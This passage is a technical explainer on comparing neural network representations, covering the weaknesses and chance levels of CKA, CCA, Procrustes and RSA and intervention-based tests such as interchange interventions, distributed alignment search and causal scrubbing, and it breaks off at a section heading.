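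The other reasons concern training. Gradient descent learns first along the input directions with the most variance, so scale affects what a network learns. Networks that start from different random weights also tend to agree on their highest-variance directions, but CCA gives these directions no more weight than the lowest-variance ones.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, each trained from different random starting weights. For every layer in one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy, then checked whether the two layers were at the same depth. They were 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, 10.6% with CCA using mean squared correlations, and 1.4% with CCA using mean correlations.

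This is good evidence that CKA detects something that training reproduces. On transformers, however, every measure identified a fair number of layers, and CCA with squared correlations did slightly better than most, so CCA doesn't always fail. The objections about training also don't settle whether a low-variance direction carries a variable the algorithm needs.

### Dominant directions and distant points

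CKA can miss such a variable. Kornblith and colleagues showed that it resembles CCA but weights each pair of principal directions by the variance along both. If we delete the second unit from the rescaled layer in our example, CKA between the layer before and after the deletion is above 0.99999999. But the readout (0.1, 10) now gives 0 for both (0, 1) and (0, −1), instead of 1 and −1.

Ding and colleagues found the same weakness in trained networks in 2021. According to *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022), removing low-variance directions barely changed CKA, even when a classifier trained on the activations became much less accurate.

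Procrustes distance is somewhat more sensitive to small directions than CKA. In our example, the two units contribute 20 and 0.2 to the overlap between the layers. The second unit makes up 1% of their sum, which Procrustes distance uses, but only 0.01% of the sum of their squares, which CKA uses. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows the same difference on recorded neural activity, by adjusting an artificial dataset step by step to raise its similarity to the recordings. The dataset reproduced the highest-variance component first, and at any given score it had captured more of the smaller components under a Procrustes measure than under CKA.

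A few unusual inputs can also dominate CKA. Davari and colleagues worked out what happens when we copy a representation and move some of its points far away in one direction. If we move a single point *x*, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

(1/(*n* − 1)) × (‖*x*‖² / average squared length) × √PR

Here PR, the participation ratio, is a rough count of the directions that share the variance. It equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and a point of average length, CKA falls to about 0.001, even though all but one of the vectors are the same in both tables before centring.

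Moving the activations for a whole class of inputs has a similar effect. The classes can remain just as easy to separate, and the next layer's output doesn't change if its weights are at right angles to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues also changed trained networks to make CKA high or low as they chose, with little change in the networks' behaviour. A low CKA score is therefore weak evidence of a functional difference unless one has checked for outliers.

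Measures that use only the order of distances limit this damage. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, used comparisons of the form "*A* is closer to *B* than to *C*" and measured the share on which two networks agree. Moving one point among *n* changes the score by at most 3/*n*, or 0.0003 for 10,000 inputs, because only comparisons that involve that point can change. The measure discards the sizes of the distances, so a score of 1 means only that, for every input, both networks rank the other inputs in the same order of distance.

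### Scores that arise by chance

A CKA of 0.71 sounds fairly high, but CKA is rarely near zero on small samples, even for unrelated layers. One way to find the chance level is to shuffle the rows of *Y*, which pairs each activation vector in one network with a random input's vector in the other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average over all shuffles:

average CKA = √(PR*ₓ* PR*ᵧ*) / (*n* − 1)

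In our example the participation ratios are 2 and about 1, so the chance level is √2/3, or 0.47. Of the 24 ways to pair up the inputs, eight give a CKA of 0.71, the same as the correct pairing, and a CCA score of 1. So with four inputs, neither score is evidence that the layers are related.

The chance level falls with larger samples and tends to rise with wider layers. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most versions of CKA gave stable scores with 10,000 images, but that RBF CKA with a narrow kernel needed 30,000.

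Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed a correction that works for any measure. They shuffle the inputs many times, take roughly the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold τ, and convert an observed score *s* into

max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ))

for measures whose highest value is 1. In our example τ is 0.71, so the corrected score is 0. Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the highest score. The more layers there are, the higher this maximum tends to be by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore recompute the maximum for each shuffle.

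Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that networks become more alike as they grow more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. For 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, they correlated the pair's similarity score with the language model's capability. The correction lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap, the share of each input's *k* nearest neighbours on which two networks agree. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

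Shi and colleagues dispute the second half of that conclusion. The threshold for a maximum over layers depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that produced the observed maximum. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end, the correction did not change the sign of the trend in any of the four families they tested.

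But their own trends also depend on preprocessing. For a third family, BLOOMZ, the trend in CKA at middle layers went from 0.70 to −1.00 when they normalised the vectors' lengths without first clipping extreme values. The study also includes only three sizes of LLaMA-1, too few for a statistically significant trend. Whether overall geometry converges remains an open question.

Neighbour overlap has a known chance level, *k*/(*n* − 1), but the overlap also depends on the sample. With *k* = 10, Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of images grew from 256 to 16,384. An input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger set, so the comparison is finer. The chance level fell proportionally more, from 0.039 to 0.0006.

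Some of these measures are also stricter than others. Two networks that agree exactly on all distances also agree on the order of those distances, and networks that agree on the order also agree on every set of nearest neighbours. The converses are false, so two networks can have the same nearest neighbours and a low CKA.

### Testing the measures themselves

A corrected score can show whether two layers are more alike than chance, but not whether the measure responds to differences that affect performance. Ding and colleagues tested this by varying the random starting weights, removing principal directions from the activations, or using unusual inputs, then checking whether similarity scores fell along with accuracy. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that Procrustes distance generally tracked accuracy better than CKA or PWCCA. In another experiment, where units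 were deleted from image classifiers, both Procrustes distance and CKA did better than CCA. The survey also describes tests in which no measure was consistently the best.

Phoneticians can place vowels on a plane by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which they measure from recordings. Khaous and Wisniewski used this plane as a reference from outside the networks. They averaged each model's activations over all instances of a vowel and used RSA to compare the distances between vowels in the model with those on the plane. Their study covered fifteen languages and 27 representations, including trained speech models, standard sound features and untrained networks.

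Trained speech models matched the plane better than sound features that involve no learning, and this gap of 0.0545 was the main effect of interest. But two analysts who each picked five English vowels at random would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average. Using 28 vowels instead of five changed the gap by only 0.005.

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Without the controls, such as untrained networks, the correlations were between 0.78 and 0.91. Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that what one compares matters more than the measure one uses. For rankings, their data support this only when the set of vowels is small. Rankings of the trained models and sound features from two random sets of five vowels had a correlation of 0.31. With fourteen vowels the correlation was 0.84, which is higher than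 the 0.64 between the rankings by RSA and Procrustes distance on English.

The sizes of these effects may be specific to speech, but the choice of inputs affects any comparison. In our two-unit example, inputs that vary only in the first coordinate would give a CKA of 1, because the rescaling would then change only their overall size. For small tasks such as XOR or modular addition, one can avoid the choice by using every possible input, but that isn't feasible for language.

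### Invariances as limits on a readout

With no measure that is best everywhere, Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, propose to state openly what each one permits. Their starting point is usable information, the information that a predictor from a given family can extract. For two layers, one chooses a family of maps and finds the member ψ that best reconstructs *Y* from *X*. The score is

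1 − min ‖*Y* − ψ(*X*)‖² / ‖*Y*‖²

One then repeats this in the other direction and keeps the lower score, so that a layer doesn't count as similar to another merely because it contains everything the other does and more.

If the family contains only rotations, the reconstruction error is the squared Procrustes distance. If it contains all linear maps (plus a constant), finding the best map is ordinary regression, done in both directions. Our rescaled layer scores 0.51 with rotations and overall scaling, and 1 with all linear maps. Enlarging the family can never lower the score, because the best map from the smaller family is still available. Almudévar and Ortega confirmed this ordering on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers.

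Experiments are needed to place CKA and RSA in this scheme, because neither measure reconstructs activations. Across pairs of layers from fully connected networks, the score for rotations with scaling accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA, 91% in RSA and 65% in SVCCA. CKA is therefore a reasonable stand-in for that score in such networks, but the study included no transformers and did not compare layers across its two main types of architecture.

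Like an alignment map, the family of functions can be too permissive, because a flexible enough family can reconstruct *Y* from any layer that gives each input a different activation vector.

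## Whether similar activations mean similar computation

A high similarity score does not guarantee that two networks compute in the same way, and a low score does not guarantee that they compute differently, although researchers often draw both conclusions. Braun and colleagues showed this for two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough that one can write down every choice of weights with the lowest possible error and compare the hidden layers.

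### Every optimal solution of a linear network

The network computes *W*₂*W*₁*x*, and its hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of its input and output. The columns of *X* are the training inputs, and the columns of *H* = *W*₁*X* are the corresponding hidden vectors. Their Gram matrix is *H*ᵀ*H*.

If a single matrix had to fit the same data, the best choice with the smallest norm would be the least-squares solution. Its singular value decomposition is *USV*ᵀ. The columns of *V* are the input directions that affect the output, the columns of *U* are the output directions they lead to, and the diagonal matrix *S* contains the strength of each link. Every optimal two-layer network has the form

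*W*₁ = *Q*√*S* *V*ᵀ + Γ₁*P*<sub>i</sub> + Γ₂*P*<sub>u</sub>

*W*₂ = *U*√*S* *Q*⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(*I* − *HH*⁺)

The leading terms do the task. *Q* can be any matrix with linearly independent columns, and its pseudo-inverse *Q*⁺ undoes it, so the two terms multiply to *USV*ᵀ. The other terms describe what the task leaves open:

- *P*<sub>i</sub> picks out input directions that occur in the training data but don't matter for the task. Γ₁ can send them almost anywhere in the hidden layer, as long as Ψ can cancel their effect on the output.
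- *P*<sub>u</sub> picks out input directions that never occur in training, so Γ₂ is arbitrary.
- *I* − *HH*⁺ picks out hidden directions that no training input reaches, so the readout weights Γ₃ are arbitrary there.

The Gram matrix depends on *Q* and Γ₁, so it can be almost anything. Braun and colleagues used 16 items in a hierarchy (a pea is a vegetable, a vegetable is a plant, and so on). Each item's input was a random vector, and the target listed which of 31 categories the item belonged to. They found an optimal network whose table of hidden activations forms a picture of an elephant, and the Gram matrix of those activations does not reflect the hierarchy. This is possible because 16 random vectors with 16 coordinates are almost certainly linearly independent, so *W*₁ can send them to any 16 hidden vectors. If those are linearly independent too, some readout gives the right answers.

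Requiring the overall map *W*₂*W*₁ to have the smallest possible norm changes how the network handles inputs outside the training data, but it does not further constrain the hidden vectors for the training inputs.

### What noise rules out

The freedom disappears if we minimise the norms of the parts instead of the norm of the product. One option is to minimise ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖², the size of the hidden activations plus the size of the readout weights. Larger activations allow smaller readout weights, and at the minimum the two balance in every hidden direction:

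*W*₂ᵀ*W*₂ = *HH*ᵀ

Minimising the norm removes any activity that the readout ignores or cancels, because that activity adds to the norm without changing the output. The hidden layer is then determined up to a rotation, which leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. In the hierarchy task, items that are closer in the hierarchy then have more similar hidden vectors. Minimising only the size of the weights, ‖*W*₁‖² + ‖*W*₂‖², also gives a unique Gram matrix, but this one mixes the hierarchy with the similarities between the input vectors.

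The network from the earlier sections that adds two coordinates is a small example. Its inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

| Network | Readout | Hidden vector for (1, 0) | Hidden vector for (0, 1) | ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 6 |
| Rescaled by diag(10, 0.1) | (0.1, 10) | (10, 0) | (0, 0.1) | 300.03 |
| Minimum | (1.41, 0) | (0.71, 0) | (0.71, 0) | 4 |

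All three networks compute the same function, which gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same output. Only the minimum also gives them the same hidden vector.

Robustness to noise in the weights favours this kind of solution. The readout weights multiply any error in *W*₁, and the hidden activations multiply any error in *W*₂. If the noise in each layer has a suitable scale, the expected error is therefore proportional to ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² plus a constant, and only the minimum solutions are optimal. Noise in the inputs doesn't favour them, because it passes through both layers, so the extra error depends only on the product *W*₂*W*₁. Good performance on new data doesn't constrain the hidden layer either. New data can only determine what the product should do in directions that were missing from training, and many pairs of layers have the same product.

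Nobody has a full list of optimal solutions for networks with activation functions, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, then adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels on the training set stayed the same, although its exact outputs could change.

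Other versions of the network computed exactly the same function, so their test error was unchanged without noise. Some had rescaled or duplicated units, and others had extra idle units with random incoming weights and no outgoing ones. Noise in the weights raised the test error more in these versions than in the original network, though less so with duplicated units, whose errors partly average out. The simulations agree with the linear theory, but they cover only two-layer networks on one easy dataset.

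### High similarity without a shared computation

Two networks can have identical hidden layers and still give different outputs. If one network adds its hidden layer's two coordinates with the readout (1, 1) and the other subtracts them with (1, −1), every similarity measure gives their hidden layers a perfect score. These two networks share the steps up to the hidden layer, but a high score doesn't guarantee that other networks do.

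Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. The score depended mainly on which kinds of solution they compared, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function. Networks that also carried irrelevant input directions were the best predictors, because their hidden layers contained more to predict from.

The choice of inputs can also produce a high score. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) compares two systems that process points in a plane. In one system, the similarity of two hidden vectors depends on the distance between the points, and in the other it depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the points formed clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are far apart and in different directions from the origin,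 the two systems' similarity tables were highly correlated. The correlation was low when the clusters were around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are far apart but in the same direction.

They then built the same kind of coincidence into photographs. They measured the distances between categories in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to sort images into ten categories. They added a single pixel to every image, with one position for each category, and chose the positions so that the distances between them mirrored those measured in the network. A second network trained on these images classified them perfectly but performed near chance when the pixel was missing, so it had learned to rely almost entirely on the pixel.

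On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower for networks trained with pixel positions that did not mirror the distances.

Recordings from the visual cortex gave similar results. A network that relied on a small white patch matched the activity of macaque neurons as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. For human data, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand instead of copying the measured distances. They followed an obvious hierarchy, with animate things apart from inanimate ones and faces apart from bodies, and the score again equalled that of a normally trained network. Many features of real images, including colour and texture, could follow such a hierarchy.

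These experiments show that RSA scores can be misleading, but Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show that any published match is due to a confound. The misleading scores were also easy to detect, because the networks that relied on the pixel no longer resembled the normal one when tested on images without it. With natural images, it is much harder to know which feature to remove.

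Scores can mislead even without a confound, because networks represent some features they compute much more strongly than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two features of a binary string, an easy linear one and a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network reported both correctly on new inputs, and its last layer used each in the same way, to make a yes-or-no decision. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, while the hard feature explained only about 5%.

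As a result, RSA rated this network as very similar to networks that computed only the easy feature and very different from networks that computed only the hard one, even though it computed both. Part of this bias comes from the order of learning, since networks tend to learn simple features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

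### Low similarity despite a shared task or method

Networks trained on the same hard tasks did not have very similar activations. In one comparison, their activations were less similar to one another than to those of networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this partly to nonlinear features, which can be represented in several ways that no linear map can convert into each other.

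For example, one of the two XOR recipes from the first section computes A OR B and A AND B before its last gate. This pair of outputs is the same for inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). The other recipe computes A AND NOT B and B AND NOT A, and that pair is the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no function can compute either pair from the other. A low similarity score would be correct as a measure of whether the recipes share their steps, but wrong as a measure of whether they solve the same task.

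Almudévar and Ortega make the general point that if two layers hold the same information about the input, they also hold the same information about every quantity computed from it. Two layers can hold the same information about one such quantity and still differ in what they hold about the input, because a layer may discard anything its own task doesn't need. For example, both pairs of gates hold everything about the XOR of the inputs, but each discards a different distinction between inputs. The result covers only what could be read out of a layer, not which steps produced the layer or what the rest of the network does with it.

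Some versions of a representation differ only in an arbitrary choice. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, studied four ReLU units that encode a direction in the plane. The units' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each unit responds to inputs within 90 degrees of its own. We can turn the whole set by any angle φ:

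| Input | Activations at φ = 0 | Activations at φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

At any φ, a linear readout can recover the input exactly, because opposite units compute ReLU(*a*) and ReLU(−*a*), whose difference is *a*. But the inner product between the hidden vectors for neighbouring inputs is sin φ cos φ, which varies between 0 and 0.5. For these four inputs, linear CKA between the two versions is 0.82. The Gram matrix would stay the same only if turning the inputs rotated all the hidden vectors together, and with ReLU units it usually doesn't.

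The effect also appears in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of one handwritten character. The more two networks differed in φ, the lower their CKA was, with a correlation of −0.91. How accurately the networks reproduced their inputs did not depend on φ.

Adding units weakens the effect if each unit still responds to half of all directions. When the number of units *n* is a multiple of four, the similarity of two inputs 90 degrees apart varies by (2/*n*) tan(π/*n*), which is 0.5 for four units and 0.02 for sixteen. However, training sometimes undid this benefit by lining up 15 units along only four directions.

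The versions are interchangeable only for tasks that treat all directions alike. A linear readout can separate the horizontal inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from the vertical ones at φ = 0 but not at 45 degrees, because there the activations for the two horizontal inputs have the same sum as those for the two vertical inputs. The lower CKA therefore reflects a difference that matters for a network that has to tell horizontal inputs from vertical ones.

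Homomorphic encryption is a more extreme case. It encrypts data so that a computer can calculate with the encrypted values. Decrypting the result of any step gives what the same step would have produced on the original data. Lampinen and colleagues use it to argue that a system can carry out an orderly computation on states that look unrelated to that computation.

A toy version, far too simple to be secure, replaces each number *a* from 0 to 5 by the remainder of 3ᵃ after division by 7:

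| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To add two numbers modulo 6, we multiply their codes and take the remainder after division by 7. The codes for 2 and 3 are 2 and 6, so 2 + 3 becomes 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5, the code for 5. Every step corresponds to a step of ordinary modular addition, but the distances between codes don't match the distances between numbers. In real encryption schemes, the codes look random to anyone without the key.

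A similarity score between the encrypted computation and the original could therefore be at chance level even though the two correspond step by step. Whether they count as the same algorithm depends on whether we accept decryption as a translation. The example proves that matching computations can have completely dissimilar representations, but it isn't evidence that this happens in trained networks. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits may push learning systems towards simpler representations.

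### Why trained networks may still be comparable

Most of the counterexamples so far depend on someone choosing the weights, inputs or code, but training does not pick a solution at random. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent seems biased toward solutions with small norms, and the Gram matrix of their MNIST network reflected the digit classes until they altered it. If two networks have reached minimum-norm solutions of the same kind, comparing their Gram matrices provides some information about the task they have learned.

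*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) reaches a stronger conclusion for deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Almost all optimal solutions have unaligned representations, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers changes the representations but not the network's output. But the randomness of SGD acts roughly like a penalty on the squared size of the gradients that singles out one solution.

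A network with one weight per layer shows why. Its output is *w*₂*w*₁*x*, so multiplying *w*₁ by *a* and dividing *w*₂ by *a* doesn't change the output. But it divides the gradient for *w*₁ by *a* and multiplies the gradient for *w*₂ by *a*. The penalty is therefore *A*/*a*² + *Ba*², where *A* and *B* are the original squared gradients, and it is smallest when *a*⁴ = *A*/*B*.

With full matrices, the same argument determines every layer's representation up to rotation and overall scale. The result holds for networks of different widths and depths, even if one network's inputs have been multiplied by an invertible matrix. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) reports that two six-layer networks trained on differently transformed MNIST images became aligned in every pair of layers.

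The proof assumes that the errors remaining after training are independent of the input, which is often false for real tasks. Every layer in one network also matches every layer in the other, even if one network has two layers and the other has six, so a perfect score doesn't show which layers perform corresponding computations. The theorem shows that the two networks share a representation of the task, but it doesn't cover the order of their steps.

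The kind of regularisation also matters. According to *Neural Thermodynamics*, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, leads to representations that are not universal. This is consistent with the unique Gram matrix that Braun and colleagues found for the smallest weights, because that matrix depends on how the inputs are encoded. Two networks trained with weight decay will have the same Gram matrix if they are given the same inputs, but generally not if those inputs are encoded differently for each network. Noise in the weights instead favours a Gram matrix that stays the same under any invertible re-encoding of the inputs.

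For nonlinear networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. On artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar output distributions and representations. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the agreement often observed between separately trained systems, and a high similarity score fits both equally well. Limits on what is efficient to compute or easy to learn may force the systems towards the same solution. Or the systems may agree mainly on the easiest features, which dominate the scores whether or not they matter most for the computation.

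## Testing a proposed algorithm by intervening on the network

Similarity scores come from observing networks as they run. To learn whether a network uses a value it seems to store, we have to change the value and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Causal abstraction, the theory behind such tests, requires the network and the algorithm to match under every intervention that the translation between them covers.

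Most tests use interchange interventions, which copy only states that the network reaches on some input. Geiger and colleagues use the same runs to translate network states into values of the algorithm's variable, so a state that occurs on an input stands for the variable's value on that input. If two inputs produce the same state but different values of the variable, the match fails. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that passing these tests is a weaker condition than full causal abstraction, because the tests leave out every state that the network never produces by itself.

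### A single interchange intervention

The hand-built network for hierarchical equality is supposed to hold *P*, the truth value of *a* = *b*, in its first two hidden units. We can test this with the base input 1, 0, 0, 1 and the source input 1, 1, 0, 0.

1. Run the source input. Since *a* = *b*, the first two hidden units are 0, 0.
2. Run the base input as far as the first hidden layer, which is 1, 0, 0, 1.
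3. Overwrite the first two units with the source's values, which gives 0, 0, 0, 1.
4. Run the rest of the network. Now *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, so the output is 0.01, which means "false".
5. Make the same change in the algorithm. *P* is "true" on the source input and *Q* is "false" on the base input, so the algorithm also gives "false".

Both inputs give "true" when we run them normally, so the network can't pass this test by repeating either answer.

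Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. The 16 possible inputs form 256 pairs of base and source, and the network passes the test for *P* on all of them. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA on those pairs is ordinary accuracy. A three-shape version by Geiger and colleagues has 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs for each variable, and 531,441 ways to swap both variables from separate sources. For larger tasks, researchers have to test a sample of the possible interventions.

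Suppose we claim instead that the first unit alone holds *P*. With base 0, 1, 0, 1 and source 1, 1, 0, 0, the first unit is 0 in both runs, so the swap has no effect and the network still outputs "true", but the algorithm predicts "false". Over all 256 pairs, the IIA for this claim is 69%. Copying nothing would score 50%, because base and source have the same value of *P* half the time.

IIA compares only outputs, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises it for ignoring the algorithm's variables, mechanisms and causal graph. For example, if a proposed algorithm includes a step that never affects the output, IIA cannot show that the network lacks that step. *PLOT* (2026) treats a high IIA as support for a match on the tested pairs, but not as proof of an exact abstraction.

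### Learning a rotation before the swap

Nobody knows in advance where a trained network represents each of the algorithm's variables. The Stanford AI Lab describes the number of possible alignments between variables and parts of the network as astronomically large. A variable may also be spread over units that represent other variables, as in the AND network whose weights rotate its inputs by 20 degrees.

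Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses both problems. One chooses a layer and a number of coordinates for each variable, starts with some rotation matrix *R*, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the base and source inputs as far as the chosen layer, and multiply both activation vectors by *R*.
2. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source vector to the base vector.
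3. Multiply the result by the inverse of *R* and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust *R* by gradient descent to reduce the error.

Training changes only *R*, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. The restriction to rotations matters because an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a ReLU network that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly. These are the IIA scores for its first hidden layer, with 16 units in the layer and eight rotated coordinates for each variable in the DAS column:

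| Algorithm | DAS | Best group of neighbouring units | Units closest to the DAS rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality relation | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of first argument | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

If the test had intervened on whole units, it would have rejected the algorithm that uses *P* and *Q*. ReLU layers have a privileged basis, but this network did not represent each variable in its own units. The score of 0.90 probably reflects an imperfect search, because a match with the first algorithm implies a match with the second. A low DAS score therefore doesn't rule out a good alignment.

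The coordinates for *P* might also have held the objects *a* and *b*, with the comparison made later. Geiger and colleagues tested this by training a second rotation to find the identity of *a* within those coordinates, but it scored 0.51, about chance. They got a different result with the language model BERT, which they had tested on whether one sentence follows from another. A variable for whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "mammal") had an IIA of 1.00, but a second rotation split its coordinates into the identities of the two words with an IIA of 0.98. A perfect score for a variable can therefore mean that the layer stores the information needed to compute it, not necessarily the variable itself.

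Geiger and colleagues measured these scores on the same data they used to train the rotations, and each score is the best of three attempts. They also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS failed in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. An untrained network is therefore a necessary control when the hidden layer is wide.

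### What an IIA of 90% means

For a yes-or-no task, the first baseline for IIA is 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. When many outputs are possible, chance is close to zero, and the network's own accuracy is a more useful baseline. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, test only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that the network's ordinary mistakes don't count against the explanation. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA can exceed the network's accuracy when the alignment map is linear, and suggested that the map may have learned part of the task itself.

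Even with the right baseline, very different networks can get the same score. Suppose we test *P* on 100 base inputs, each paired with 100 sources that have the opposite value of *P*, so the answer should always flip. One network that scores 90% follows the algorithm, but the swap disturbs other activations and spoils a tenth of the outputs in no particular pattern. Another with the same score follows the algorithm on only 90 of the base inputs. It has memorised the answers to the other ten, and these reach the output by a route that the swap doesn't affect.

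| Network | IIA on 90 base inputs | IIA on the other ten | Overall IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right algorithm with noise | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Memorised answers for ten inputs | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The overall score also depends on the choice of sources. If half of them had the same value of *P* as the base, the network with memorised answers would score 95%, because an unchanged answer would be correct for those pairs. The noisy network would still score 90%.

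Li and colleagues separate such cases by looking at which pairs of inputs fail. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model to compute (*x* AND *y*) OR *z*, where *x*, *y* and *z* are comparisons between parts of the input. DAS found a place in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. They then linked two inputs if swapping their states gave the predicted result for both, and searched for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs were linked.

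In most inputs in this group, *x* AND *y* was false, so the answer was *z*. In most of the remaining inputs, *x* AND *y* was true. IIA was high for pairs of inputs from the same group and low for pairs from different groups. The failures are consistent with this part of the network encoding *z* rather than the full answer. If it encoded exactly *z*, random pairs would give an IIA of 13/16, or 0.81. Adding *x* AND *y* to the algorithm as a separate variable led to a nearly perfect match elsewhere in layer 7.

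Approximate causal abstraction is a more general way to grade a partial match. It requires a measure of the difference between the network's translated state and the algorithm's state, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the differences. IIA scores each output as right or wrong and takes the mean, whereas Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2019 to use the largest difference.

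In an example from Geiger and colleagues, an algorithm that can add only multiples of ten stands in for ordinary addition. If we round both numbers down before adding, the result equals the true sum rounded down, unless their last digits add up to ten or more, in which case it is 10 too low. The mean error is 4.5 and the largest error is 10. On a yes-or-no task, a single failure produces the largest possible error, so a limit on the largest error rejects both the noisy network and the one with memorised answers. Showing that a network meets this limit requires testing every intervention or proving a bound.

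Sampling adds uncertainty to the mean as well. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an estimate of an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. After *n* random tests, the true value lies within

√(log(2/δ) / 2*n*)

of the observed one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points. The formula assumes that one chose *n* in advance. If researchers watch the score and stop when they like it, the simplest valid correction widens the margin to 9.5 points, although Asiaee's experiments with a more efficient method needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests. A different distribution of interventions also makes for a different claim. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping it with probability 0.5.

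### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, measures how much of a network's performance remains after we replace all the activations that should be replaceable if a hypothesis is true. We replace activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs. If an activation is supposed to represent a variable, we replace it with one from a random input on which that variable has the same value. The procedure works backwards from the output and applies the same rule to every connection.

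When the hand-built network is given the input 1, 0, 0, 1, the units for *P* can take their values from any input with *a* ≠ *b*, and the units for *Q* from any input with *c* ≠ *d*. The hidden layer might become 0, 1, 1, 0 instead of 1, 0, 0, 1, but the output is still 0. If we wrongly say that the first unit alone holds *P*, the second unit gets a random value and accuracy falls from 100% to 69%.

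In an IIA test, the algorithm usually predicts that some answers will change, whereas in causal scrubbing the answer should always stay the same. Geiger and colleagues note that causal scrubbing doesn't intervene on the algorithm. It only uses the algorithm to determine which inputs can replace each other. As a result, a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters gets a perfect score without explaining anything, because it allows no real replacements.

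Recent work often uses simpler tests. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes tests that replace activations outside a circuit with their averages, and presents full causal scrubbing as a future goal.

### Circuit faithfulness

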